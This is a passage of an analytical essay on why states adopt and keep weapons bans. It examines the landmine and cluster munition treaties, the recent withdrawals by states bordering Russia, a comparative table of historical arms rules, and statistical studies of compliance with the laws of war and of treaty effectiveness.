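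Starting from weapons that states eventually regulated and looking backwards also creates a selection problem, because we will nearly always find an earlier attempt that seems to have prepared the way. Similar attempts to restrict submarines did not lead to a ban. States discussed banning them in 1899 and again in 1921–22, and wrote rules for their use in 1930 and 1936, but navies still have them.

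## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans made without the leading military powers

In the 1990s a group of small and middle-sized states banned anti-personnel mines without waiting for the great powers, although armies all over the world were using them. These mines explode when someone steps on them or comes near them. A decade later much the same group banned cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to go off at first, so, like mines, they keep killing civilians long after a war ends.

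### Why the CCW produced so little

Seven states led by Sweden proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974, when only the United States, Britain, France and Germany had the technology. Two years later the proposal had just thirteen supporters, and they dropped it in favour of milder ideas that seemed more likely to pass. Erickson, in *Changing History?*, mainly blames superpower interests for the proposal's failure.

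Cluster munitions are a difficult case for the argument that early bans are easier. An attempt to ban them failed when four states had the technology, but a ban succeeded in 2008, by which time at least 77 states had stockpiled them. The outcome depended more on which states had the weapon than on how many did.

The major powers argued that guerrillas and badly run armies caused the harm from landmines, and some states thought self-destructing mines would solve the problem. The CCW's 1980 protocol only restricted how and where armies could lay mines. Better evidence of the harm emerged in the 1980s, when aid organisations reached mined areas in Afghanistan and Indochina. But when the CCW's members reviewed the protocol in 1996, decisions required consensus, so the states that wanted mines could block a total ban, and the members settled for somewhat tighter limits.

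Apart from the veto, bans were hard to pass in the CCW because delegates treated even a hypothetical lawful use of a weapon as a reason not to ban it, and someone can nearly always think of such a use.

### The Ottawa and Oslo processes

In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting governments to come back in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. The method had four parts:

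- Governments agreed on the aim before they negotiated. They came to write a total ban, so they didn't have to debate whether to have one.
- Axworthy's deadline left opponents little time to stall.
- The organisers dropped the consensus rule, so no single state could block the text.
- Campaigners worked alongside the diplomats. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six humanitarian groups had founded, brought survivors' stories, evidence about civilian harm, and retired officers who testified that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value.

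The United States asked for exceptions to suit its security interests, and the organisers refused. Russia attended only as an observer, and China stayed away. Some mine producers supported the ban because they expected to profit more from clearing mines than from selling cheap ones. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and it took effect in March 1999.

Agreeing on the aim in advance probably mattered more than dropping the veto. Most governments that would have used a veto did not want to help write a total ban, so they had already excluded themselves.

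Norway launched a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, after Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon the year before and talks in the CCW had stalled again. The campaigners had a harder job this time because the United States and Russia had used cluster munitions in recent wars and considered them valuable, and several American allies at the talks had their own stocks.

The negotiators kept the total ban but defined the weapon narrowly. A munition falls outside the ban if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable itself. Armies with enough money could therefore replace their old stocks with legal munitions. Even so, by Erickson's count the treaty began with 107 backers, fewer than the mine ban had.

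### Members, stockpiles and use

The mine ban now has 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas are not parties. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the cluster munition ban has 112 parties and that another 12 states have signed but not ratified it.

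Brazil, Greece, Romania and Türkiye belong to the mine ban treaty but not to the cluster munition treaty. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), an annual survey by campaigners, lists all four among the states that produce cluster munitions or haven't ruled out producing them. The two treaties came out of similar campaigns and have similar terms, so these governments probably joined only the first because they valued cluster munitions more than mines.

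The clearest effect of the bans is on stockpiles. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiled mines, more than 55 million in all. Forty-one parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, according to the convention's *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). Armies would presumably have scrapped some of this old stock anyway, but the treaties demanded far more than the ban on undetectable fragments did. Their members have also cleared a lot of land. The number of states with mined territory fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

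Members have mostly complied. No party to the cluster munition ban is confirmed to have used the weapon since 2008. Some members of the mine ban have missed their deadlines for destroying stocks. Greece, one of these members, destroyed more than 81,000 mines in five months of 2025 and shipped over 260,000 to Croatia for destruction (TRANSCEND Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*).

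Non-members changed their behaviour too, at least for a while. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and Erickson found that by 2017 many of the powerful states outside the mine ban were generally complying with it. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped producing them.

Much of this restraint has since weakened. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). Human Rights Watch reports evidence of recent production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania, and says that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The ICBL found new use of mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by armed groups in twelve countries.

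Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But this total is a poor measure of how well states are keeping the ban. In Syria, for example, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, mainly because people were returning to land that was already mined. Cluster munition casualties reflect current use more closely, because new attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 that Mines Action Canada (2026) reports for 2025.

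### The withdrawals and the war in Ukraine

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition ban. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the mine ban on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They cited the "security situation in our region". Russia is outside both treaties and has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The departing states wanted mines as well as the legal freedom to have them, and Al Jazeera reported in October 2026 that Finland was seeking a million mines.

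Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign against cluster munitions, said that Lithuania's decision had already affected the mine ban and warned of "a wider domino effect" (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025). The timing fits her claim, but all five governments were responding to the same war and might well have left the mine ban without Lithuania's example.

Ukraine couldn't leave so easily, because the mine ban doesn't release a state that is at war. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's massive use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The other parties met that December, without Ukraine, and concluded that the treaty allows no suspension (Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*). Even Britain, one of Ukraine's main supporters, agreed, although it also spoke of the "impossible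 choices" Ukraine faced (United Kingdom statement).

Ukraine never joined the cluster munition ban, so it doesn't break that treaty by using the weapon. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to deliver nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions.

Parties to the cluster munition ban held a review conference in Vientiane in September 2026. Laos had circulated a draft declaration beforehand in which members "deeply regret" the first withdrawal but describe withdrawal as an exercise of national sovereignty. The draft was firmer about use, which it condemned "by any actor, under any circumstances", and stated that "any perceived military utility is outweighed by the humanitarian harm". The head of Cambodia's mine action centre, whose country had been hit by Thai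 cluster munitions, said afterwards that the conference had condemned all use by any party (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026)).

Members had already condemned all use of cluster munitions in a 2015 declaration. Britain, Australia, Canada and Lithuania added legal reservations, which the campaign group Article 36 called "bizarre" in *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*. So Lithuania was already a hesitant member ten years before it left.

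The parties to the mine ban treaty met in Geneva from 30 November to 4 December 2026. On the opening day, the ICRC's vice-president told them that any use of anti-personnel mines by anyone under any circumstances must be condemned (ICRC (2026)).

### Did the bans hold only while nobody needed the weapons?

The withdrawals suggest that members kept the bans only until they thought the weapons useful again. All five states that left the mine ban border Russia. Finland and Poland had also been reluctant from the start and didn't become parties until 2012. In 1997 Western governments mostly expected peacekeeping missions and small wars abroad, where mines would be of little use. Mines are more useful to a government that expects to defend a long land border against a larger army.

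The clean record on cluster munitions is also limited evidence that the ban restrains states. Few of the 112 parties have fought a large land war since 2008, so few have had a strong reason to break it.

The other view is that stigma still restrains most states and makes these weapons politically harder to use. The five withdrawals left 162 states in the mine ban, including Norway, which borders Russia. Lebanon joined recently even though Israel, with which it has fought repeatedly, is not a party. The states that left gave six months' notice and defended their decision in public, and Ukraine looked for a legal formula instead of ignoring the treaty. However, this behavior could reflect respect for treaties in general more than horror of mines.

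Norway is the best evidence for stigma, but it isn't conclusive. Norway helped create both bans, and its border with Russia is short and remote, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Most of the remaining members face no likely invasion, so we can infer little from their continued membership about what they would do if they faced one. On balance, the first view explains the withdrawals better. Stigma probably explains some of the restraint by states outside the treaties, such as the long pause in trade, because those states had made no legal promise.

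Both views leave out whether a member's main rival has also joined. The mine ban sets the same terms for every party, but it was never neutral between Finland and Russia because it bound only Finland. This mattered little while Finland thought a Russian attack unlikely. Greece and Türkiye, which are old rivals, joined the ban on the same day in 2003, and neither has left. The neutrality hypothesis predicts both Finland's withdrawal and Greece and Türkiye's continued membership, if we judge neutrality between rivals and not just from the treaty's text. Military value alone would also predict the withdrawals, but it can't explain why Greece and Türkiye waited to join together.

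### Which weapons suit this kind of campaign

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They looked separately at the issue, the actors and the institution where states negotiated. They doubted that a strategy that suited these weapons would work for autonomous weapons, for which campaigners now want a similar process.

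This comparison suggests that visible victims help a campaign but aren't essential. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could show the public thousands of injured civilians, whereas the case against blinding lasers rested on the suffering of soldiers, as Project Ploughshares notes, citing Rosert and Sauer.

All three weapons were also objects that a treaty could define, and armies kept a legal substitute for each. They could still use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers, anti-vehicle mines instead of anti-personnel mines, and more advanced submunitions instead of the banned kind. Erickson argues that such substitutes made it easier for militarily strong states to tolerate a strict treaty.

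The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows what can happen when the weapons being regulated have no substitute. It covers everything from rifles to warships, and an exporter can't sell something else instead. Its supporters also thought that a treaty without the United States or Russia, the two largest exporters, would achieve little. They delayed formal negotiations until the United States agreed to take part in late 2009, and at its insistence they kept the consensus rule. They left out arms transfers to non-state groups because the United States would not accept their inclusion. The resulting treaty leaves governments a lot of room to interpret its criteria and has no means of enforcement.

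In 2017, supporters of a nuclear ban used the landmine method to negotiate a total ban without the nuclear powers. They proposed a clear rule and could point to the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The method seems to work best for a weapon that armies can replace and that most member states don't expect to need. For other weapons, campaigners may have to choose between a strict treaty without the major powers and a weak one that includes some of them.

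### The cases compared

The table includes attempts that failed, because a list of treaties alone would hide what states refused.

| Rule | Who stood to lose | Military value as judged then | Clear line | Verification | Participation | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded soldiers, 1864 | Nobody in particular | Very low | Yes | None | Nearly universal today | Unevenly |
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Britain | Low to moderate | Yes | None | 19 states | In purpose, not to the letter |
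| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Britain | Moderate | Yes | None | Most powers, but not the US | Yes |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Nobody knew | Unknown | No | None | Most powers | No |
| Bombs from balloons, 1907 | Leaders in aviation | Rising | Yes | None, but use is visible | Most great powers stayed out | No |
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Japan | High | Yes | From outside | Main naval powers | For over a decade |
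| Gas, 1925 | Nobody in particular | Modest, disputed | Yes | None, but use is visible | Most powers, the US much later | Mostly, where the enemy could retaliate |
| Prisoners, 1929 | Japan, in its own view | Moderate | Mostly | Camp visits | Not Japan or the Soviet Union | Mostly in the west, not in the east |
| Submarine attacks, 1930 and 1936 | Germany | High | Yes, but hard to follow | None | Main naval powers | No |
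| Bombing and nuclear weapons, 1949 | US, Britain | Very high | Not settled | None | Refused | – |
| Civil wars, 1949 | Britain, France | High | No | None | Nearly universal | Often not |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | States without nuclear weapons | Very high | Yes | Inspections | Nearly universal | Mostly |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Soviet Union | Low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | Mostly | None | Nearly universal today | Soviet Union cheated |
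| Superpower missile limits, 1972 and 1987 | Neither clearly | Very high | Yes | Satellites, later inspectors | Two states | For years |
| Protocol I, 1977 | Israel, US and others | High | Partly | Optional | 175 | Unevenly |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–89 | Both superpowers | High | No | Too intrusive | No agreement | – |
| Undetectable fragments, 1980 | Nobody | None | Yes | None | 120 | Yes, at no cost |
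| Chemical weapons, 1993 | States with large stocks | Low | Yes | Inspections | Nearly universal | Mostly, but not by Syria |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Nobody much | Low | Yes | None | 110 | Yes |
| Landmines, 1997 | States with hostile neighbours | Low for most members | Yes | Self-reporting | 162, without the US, Russia or China | Mostly, but five left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | States with large stocks | Moderate to high | Yes, but narrow | Self-reporting | 112, without the US, Russia or China | Yes, but one left |
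| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Nuclear-armed states | Very high | Yes | Inspections | No nuclear-armed state | Untested |

Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, which can bias the ratings, especially those for military value. The column on who stood to lose is somewhat less prone to this bias where governments stated their fears beforehand, as Japan did about prisoners and Britain did about expanding bullets.

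Low military value is the best predictor of whether the great powers will accept a weapons ban. The limits on battleships and missiles are exceptions, because the powers prized both weapons. These limits are also the best evidence that states will sometimes accept roughly comparable sacrifices. But only a few states took part, and each could see much of what the others were building without entering their territory.

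Neutrality is better at predicting which states will resist a rule. It fits the resistance of Britain on expanding bullets, Japan on prisoners, the Western powers on bombing in 1949 and Israel on Protocol I, as well as the five states that left the mine ban. It doesn't fit Britain and France, which accepted rules on civil wars because of shame and vague wording, or the many states that accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for other benefits.

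A clear line seems to help states keep a rule, but it isn't enough when keeping the rule would put them at too great a disadvantage in wartime, as the 1907 ban on bombing from balloons shows. Verification matters most for bans on possession that some member badly wants to break, such as the one on biological weapons. The landmine and cluster munition bans have worked fairly well with self-reporting, probably because most members had little reason to cheat.

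No rule in the table led nearly every state, including the great powers, to give up a weapon that the great powers prized. The rules that almost every state joined required little of those powers, were vague, or were unequal in their favour. This supports the less hopeful version of the neutrality hypothesis, in which states agree because they give up little that they wanted. The ban on expanding bullets is only a partial exception, because those bullets would not have decided a war.

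## Statistical studies of wars and treaties

Case histories are few, and historians tend to choose cases where something dramatic happened. Political scientists have tried to avoid these problems by coding every war between states over a century or so and looking for patterns. Nearly all of this work examines when armies keep rules, so it offers much less evidence about which rules states adopt.

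### How Morrow measured compliance

Morrow tested his theory of reciprocity on data he collected with the political scientist Hyeran Jo. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) treats one state's conduct towards one enemy on one kind of rule as a single case, so France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are two cases. The data run from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and cover nine kinds of rule: declarations of war, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, bombing from the air, conduct at sea, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. *Fear, Hope, and War* (Belanger 2014) reused the data and counted 222 pairings of a state with an enemy in 48 wars, counting each pair of enemies twice, once for each side's conduct.

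Researchers read histories of each war and scored how serious a side's violations were and how often they happened. Morrow combined the two scores into four levels:

- Full compliance: no reported violations.
- High compliance: only minor violations, or major ones that were infrequent.
- Low compliance: frequent major violations, although the rule still had some hold.
- Noncompliance: major violations on such a scale that the side was ignoring the rule.

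The researchers judged every war by the most recent standards, whether or not those standards bound anyone at the time. For bombing, they used a 1938 draft convention that no state ever signed. A state could therefore be counted as complying with a rule it had never accepted, which made it possible to compare states that had ratified a treaty with states that had not.

When Morrow and Jo lacked evidence about one side, as they often did, they assumed typical behaviour, for example that an army killed some surrendering soldiers against orders. They dropped a case if they would have had to assume both sides' conduct. For gas, they recorded full compliance if the existing literature mentioned no use, because other scholars had already investigated reports of gas attacks thoroughly.

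### Which rules armies kept

Morrow's draft chapters for IILJ report 947 cases, leaving out declarations of war and conduct that he had to assume. Compliance was full in 41%, high in 32% and low in 21%, and in the remaining 6% the warring side ignored the rule. The "high" label is generous, because in 266 of the 306 cases that received it the side committed major violations, though not often.

Compliance varies widely by rule. The combined score in this table is the sum of the two enemies' compliance levels, and ranges from 2 if both complied fully to 8 if both ignored the rule.

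| Rule | Pairs of enemies | Pairs with no violation by either side | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 79 | 2.49 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 13 | 3.29 |
| Bombing from the air | 80 | 20 | 3.39 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 12 | 3.56 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 1 | 4.18 |
| The wounded | 59 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Prisoners | 85 | 6 | 4.64 |
| Civilians | 90 | 2 | 5.09 |

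The averages in the last four rows probably look a little better than they should, because when Morrow and Jo lacked evidence about one side, they assumed its violations were infrequent. But when Morrow controls for other factors, the order stays the same except that bombing and conduct at sea swap places.

Morrow had predicted this ranking, because individual soldiers have far more chances to harm prisoners and civilians than to use gas. Undisciplined soldiers may well explain why armies almost never fully comply with the rules on prisoners and civilians. But of the 61 worst cases in his data, in which a side ignored a rule, 57 followed from government policy and only four from soldiers acting on their own.

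Other differences between the rules could also produce this ranking. Civilians can rarely retaliate against an army that mistreats them, and most armies could do without gas. Morrow assumed that any state could have acquired chemical weapons, so the 79 clean pairs probably include many with states that never had or wanted them. The depth objection applies here too, because the rule that armies kept best may be the one that required the least of them.

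### How closely enemies matched each other

The table above covers 533 pairs of enemies. Morrow counts each pair from both sides, which gives 1,066 cases. In 580 of these (54%), the two sides were at the same level of compliance. If their conduct had been unrelated, we would expect about 348 matches, or 33%. In more than 90% of cases, the two sides were no more than one level apart.

Some of this matching has nothing to do with reciprocity. The 79 pairs in which neither side used gas account for 158 of the 580 matches, and in many of those wars probably neither government was holding back for fear of the other. Enemies also fight in the same place under the same conditions, so a brutal war can make both armies behave worse without either responding to the other.

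Morrow tried to separate these explanations by controlling for the type of rule, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and whether each side was a democracy. If reciprocity exists, each side's conduct is also both a cause and an effect of the other's. To deal with this, he used a standard remedy called an instrumental variable, which replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction based on other facts about the war. This works only if those facts don't directly affect the first side's conduct, which is hard to guarantee in a war.

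The two sides' conduct remained linked despite all of this. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, a side's compliance with a rule was about one level lower if its enemy ignored the rule than if its enemy kept it fully. That difference is about as large as the gap in compliance between the rules on gas and the rules on civilians, and larger than the effect of anything else Morrow measured.

Still, reciprocity was far from strict. In the 60 cases where one side ignored a rule, the other side also ignored it in only 12, and its compliance was high or full in 24. Morrow lists sixteen stark cases of one-sided restraint. In most of them the restrained side had little means of retaliating, as when North Korea could not bomb American cities. He counts only seven as deliberate restraint, mostly armies that cared for enemy wounded although the enemy did not care for theirs.

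Morrow also looked for retaliation across different rules, such as an army attacking civilians because the enemy has killed prisoners. He tested 28 possible links between one side's conduct on one rule and the enemy's conduct on another, and only five were at least weakly significant. About three would be expected by chance, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction from retaliation. Morrow calls this weak evidence, but it suggests that a state's power to hurt the enemy by breaking one rule does little to stop the enemy from breaking another.

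### When the first violations came

Morrow's model predicts that a side that gains from breaking a rule will do so at once. Consistent with this, the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days of a war and by more than half within a month. After a year it was about an eighth of its initial level.

Once one side had broken a rule, the chance that the other would do so within five days was about five in six. This is slightly weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because the data show when each side first broke a rule but not why. Two armies that meet in their first big battle may both start killing prisoners that week without either retaliating.

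The data don't support the model's further prediction that when a first violation comes late, the side close to victory will commit it. Morrow found nine serious first violations after more than a year of war. The violator was clearly winning in none of them, and in five neither side had the advantage. The data also don't support the popular belief that desperate losers break the rules, since only one violator, Serbia in 1915, was clearly losing. Its retreating army marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners over the Albanian mountains as winter approached.

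The most useful result for the neutrality hypothesis comes from seventeen cases in which a side broke a rule early and badly although the statistical model predicted it would comply. Morrow judged that in eleven of them the violator would have been better off even if the enemy had retaliated in kind. France seized German merchant ships in 1914 while the British navy kept the German fleet in harbour. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians in 1935, when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to do the same. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas weapons.

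These cases fit the theory that reciprocity can't protect a rule when only one side gains from breaking it. They can't show how often a side in that position breaks the rule, because Morrow did not count the wars in which such a side kept it. He also made the judgements himself, knowing what each side had done.

### Where ratification seems to matter

Ratification hardly matters to compliance in the raw figures. States that had ratified the latest treaty complied fully in 41% of cases, compared with 40% for states that had not. When both enemies had ratified, the figure was 42%, compared with 39% otherwise.

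These averages mix rules that are easy to keep with rules that are hard to keep. States had more often ratified the treaties on prisoners, the wounded and civilians, where armies behave badly with or without a treaty. Sorting the rules into two groups shows the effect of this mixing. Lower scores are better, and the number of pairs is in brackets.

| Rules | Both sides had ratified | Neither had ratified |
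|---|---|---|
| Gas, ceasefires, bombing, conduct at sea | 2.84 (104) | 3.21 (119) |
| Civilians, prisoners, the wounded, cultural property | 4.40 (157) | 5.09 (47) |
| All together | 3.78 (261) | 3.74 (166) |

In each group, pairs of enemies that had both ratified the treaty behaved better than other pairs. The overall records of ratified and other pairs are still almost the same, because most of the ratified pairs are in the group with the worse record.

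However, the same problem can occur within the groups. Morrow counts no state as having ratified a treaty on bombing, so all 80 bombing pairs must be in the right-hand column of the first row. The other 39 pairs in that cell average about 2.84, the same as the pairs that had ratified. So the gap in the first row comes from bombing, and we can't attribute it to ratification. The second row might have a similar flaw, since armies treat civilians worse than they treat the wounded.

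Morrow's main analysis is less vulnerable to this because it controls for each kind of rule separately. In that analysis, joint ratification had little effect on its own but strengthened reciprocity by roughly 25% to 160%, depending on the comparison. The stronger threat of retaliation also made full compliance somewhat more likely. Compliance was worst when only one side had ratified, as we would expect if treaties work by letting enemies know what to expect from each other.

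It is less certain that treaties help by defining violations clearly. Morrow and Jo concluded in 2006 that treaty law strengthens reciprocity by clarifying what counts as a violation. In the later chapters, legal clarity made a difference only when at least one side had not ratified. But this is a weak test, because there were only ten legally disputed violations between enemies that had both ratified.

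*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. The draft chapters add that democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of any group, including dictatorships. Morrow concludes that democracies respond to legal commitments, perhaps because voters and courts can hold leaders to them, and that they don't follow humane norms simply because they are democracies.

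Bombing accounts for about a third of the bad record of democracies without a treaty. The United States in particular has relied on it in every war since 1941. The United States and Britain helped to defeat limits on bombing at Geneva in 1949 because they expected to need it, so the lack of a treaty was partly the result of their plans to bomb. It would therefore be misleading to say that they bombed cities because no treaty bound them.

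### Treaties and the killing of civilians

Other researchers have looked only at civilians, with more discouraging results. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose. Members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than other states did. This was also true of democracies that had joined and of wars in which both sides had joined.

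How and why a state was fighting did matter. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that this is strategic, because governments kill civilians when they think it will force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Neither religious and ethnic differences between the two sides nor the type of government explained the killing. The results held when Valentino and colleagues left out the world wars, and again when they left out occupations.

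Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, reached a similar view using separate data going back to 1816. He found that states attack civilians when they are desperate to limit their own losses in a costly war, or when they want to annex land and get rid of the people on it. His findings differ on some points from those of Valentino and colleagues, but he recorded only whether a side had targeted civilians, while they estimated the number of deaths. He also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians.

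Appel and Prorok (2018), in *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, covered the same wars as Valentino and colleagues but examined the influence of a state's allies and trading partners. They reasoned that a government will hold back if it expects other countries to punish it, and that countries that have ratified treaties against targeting civilians are the most likely to punish it. They found that states killed substantially fewer civilians when such countries were stronger among their allies and trading partners.

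### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Morrow's result covers eight kinds of rule, and he found that ratification works mainly by strengthening retaliation. Retaliation deters the killing of civilians less than any other violation, because the victims are usually unarmed and their own army may be unable to reach the other side's towns. If Morrow is right, we should expect treaties to do least to protect civilians. Appel and Prorok add a way of enforcing the rules that doesn't depend on the enemy.

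The measures also differ. Valentino and colleagues count civilian deaths, so they would record a large improvement if an army killed 200,000 civilians instead of 400,000, while Morrow's data would probably put the army at the same level in both cases. But recorded deaths also depend on how many civilians were within reach, how long the war lasted and how carefully anyone counted, so a moderate effect of treaties would be hard to detect. The result from Valentino and colleagues is therefore good evidence that treaties don't have a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one.

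The effects of treaties are hard to measure because governments choose which ones to join. If the governments that ratify a treaty are those that already mean to behave well, it will look effective even if it changes nothing. Political scientists call this screening, as opposed to constraining, in which the treaty itself changes what governments do. Jana von Stein had argued that screening can account for apparent treaty effects. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that treaties both screen and constrain.

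This matters in a different way for each study:

- Morrow's finding on democracies could be pure screening. He wouldn't mind this much, since in his theory ratification is useful precisely because it reveals who intends to comply. But it would mean that pressing a reluctant government to ratify would do little for its enemies' prisoners.
- Screening should have made treaties look good to Valentino and colleagues, and they still found nothing, which makes their result more convincing. The opposite bias is possible as well. Governments that join for the sake of appearances, or because they expect a terrible war and hope to protect their own people, would hide a real effect.
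- States choose their allies and trading partners, which affects Appel and Prorok's result. A government that plans a war of conquest may already have driven away the partners most likely to object. The number of countries that have ratified also grew over the century, so their measure may partly reflect changes over time in how wars are fought.

Cause and effect may also be reversed in the results on strategy. Long wars may lead armies to kill civilians, but killing civilians may also prolong wars by hardening resistance. Belanger makes a similar argument using Morrow and Jo's data. In his analysis, states that kept the laws of war better than their enemies tended to get better outcomes, for every kind of rule except ceasefires. He thinks decent treatment encourages enemies to surrender and settle.

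If Belanger is right, obeying many of these rules puts armies at little military disadvantage, and at less than their generals believe. But Morrow found that losing sides commit more violations, and defeat could easily be the cause, since an army in collapse can't feed its prisoners or control its men. So success in war may explain good conduct at least as well as good conduct explains success.

### Do treaties in general work?

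The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada and colleagues. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects with numbers, according to Hoffman's account in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

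Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to. Those on humanitarian matters, security, human rights, the environment and the sea had no measurable effect on average. Asked whether treaties work, Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier said "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, is slightly more careful and says that many treaties in these fields either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they do.

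They also compared how treaties are designed. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. The team had announced several of these comparisons in advance, including those by policy area and by enforcement, in the protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely that they picked out striking results afterwards.

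There are good reasons not to apply the verdict directly to the laws of war:

- The review covered only treaties with more than two members. That leaves out the Soviet-American missile treaties, which are some of the best evidence that arms control can work.
- When almost every state belongs to a treaty, as with the Geneva Conventions, researchers have hardly any outsiders to compare the members with.
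- Armies enforce the laws of war mainly by retaliating, which no treaty needs to mention. A treaty can therefore lack an enforcement clause and still have something behind it.
- To compare very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a large sample can score as high as a big effect in a small one, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how much treaties change.

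The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may agree to penalties mainly in treaties that they already intend to keep. But Downs and colleagues would expect the same pattern for a causal reason, which is that demanding treaties need enforcement to survive. The correlation fits both explanations. Adding penalties to a treaty that states don't want would probably just reduce the number that join.

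Two further results bear on near-universal agreements. Treaties tended to have smaller effects the more countries had negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the text gets weaker when negotiators accommodate more positions, as happened at Geneva in 1949. Studies also found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, and no effect from a treaty's entry into force. Hoffman takes this as evidence that treaties work more through social pressure than through law. It could equally mean that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

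### How many treaties have inspectors

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how members check on each other. The agreements come from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Under the strongest form of oversight, an independent body can inspect. Under weaker forms, members report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight of any kind.

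Inspections belong mostly to one period. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and, by this count, none in the 2000s. The 2010s added two, and one of those, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. (The zero for the 2000s must depend on how the team classified some treaties, because the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone relies on international nuclear inspectors.)

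The count was produced at a two-day event and gives a global ban on chemical weapons the same weight as a minor regional pact. The study calls the lack of oversight a fragile political choice, which is true of some agreements, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, states can also have more innocent reasons for doing without inspectors. Outsiders may be able to see violations anyway, as with battleships, or members may have nothing to gain from cheating. The 40% probably includes all three kinds of agreement, but the count doesn't show how many there are of each.

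Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires mutual trust at a time when rivals are very vulnerable to each other. The burst in the 1990s fits this, since the Cold War had just ended. But it may also have happened for less encouraging reasons: Russia was weak, the United States had little to fear from inspectors, and both wanted to get rid of weapons they could no longer use or afford.

### The missing evidence on adoption

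There is much less statistical evidence on why states adopt limits on war than on whether they keep them. None of the datasets above was built to explain who joined a treaty. Morrow, Valentino and colleagues, and Appel and Prorok all take ratification as given and study what happened afterward. The Uppsala count covers only treaties that exist, so it leaves out the failed proposals to ban submarines and bombers.

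The closest statistical work on joining treaties concerns the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. Jay Goodliffe, Darren Hawkins and colleagues studied how states' dependence on one another affected their decisions about the court, and Beth Simmons and Allison Danner asked whether joining it lets governments make credible commitments. These studies bear only indirectly on a rule's neutrality between rivals, because the risk that a court might prosecute a country's own leaders differs from the risk that a rule might help its rivals.

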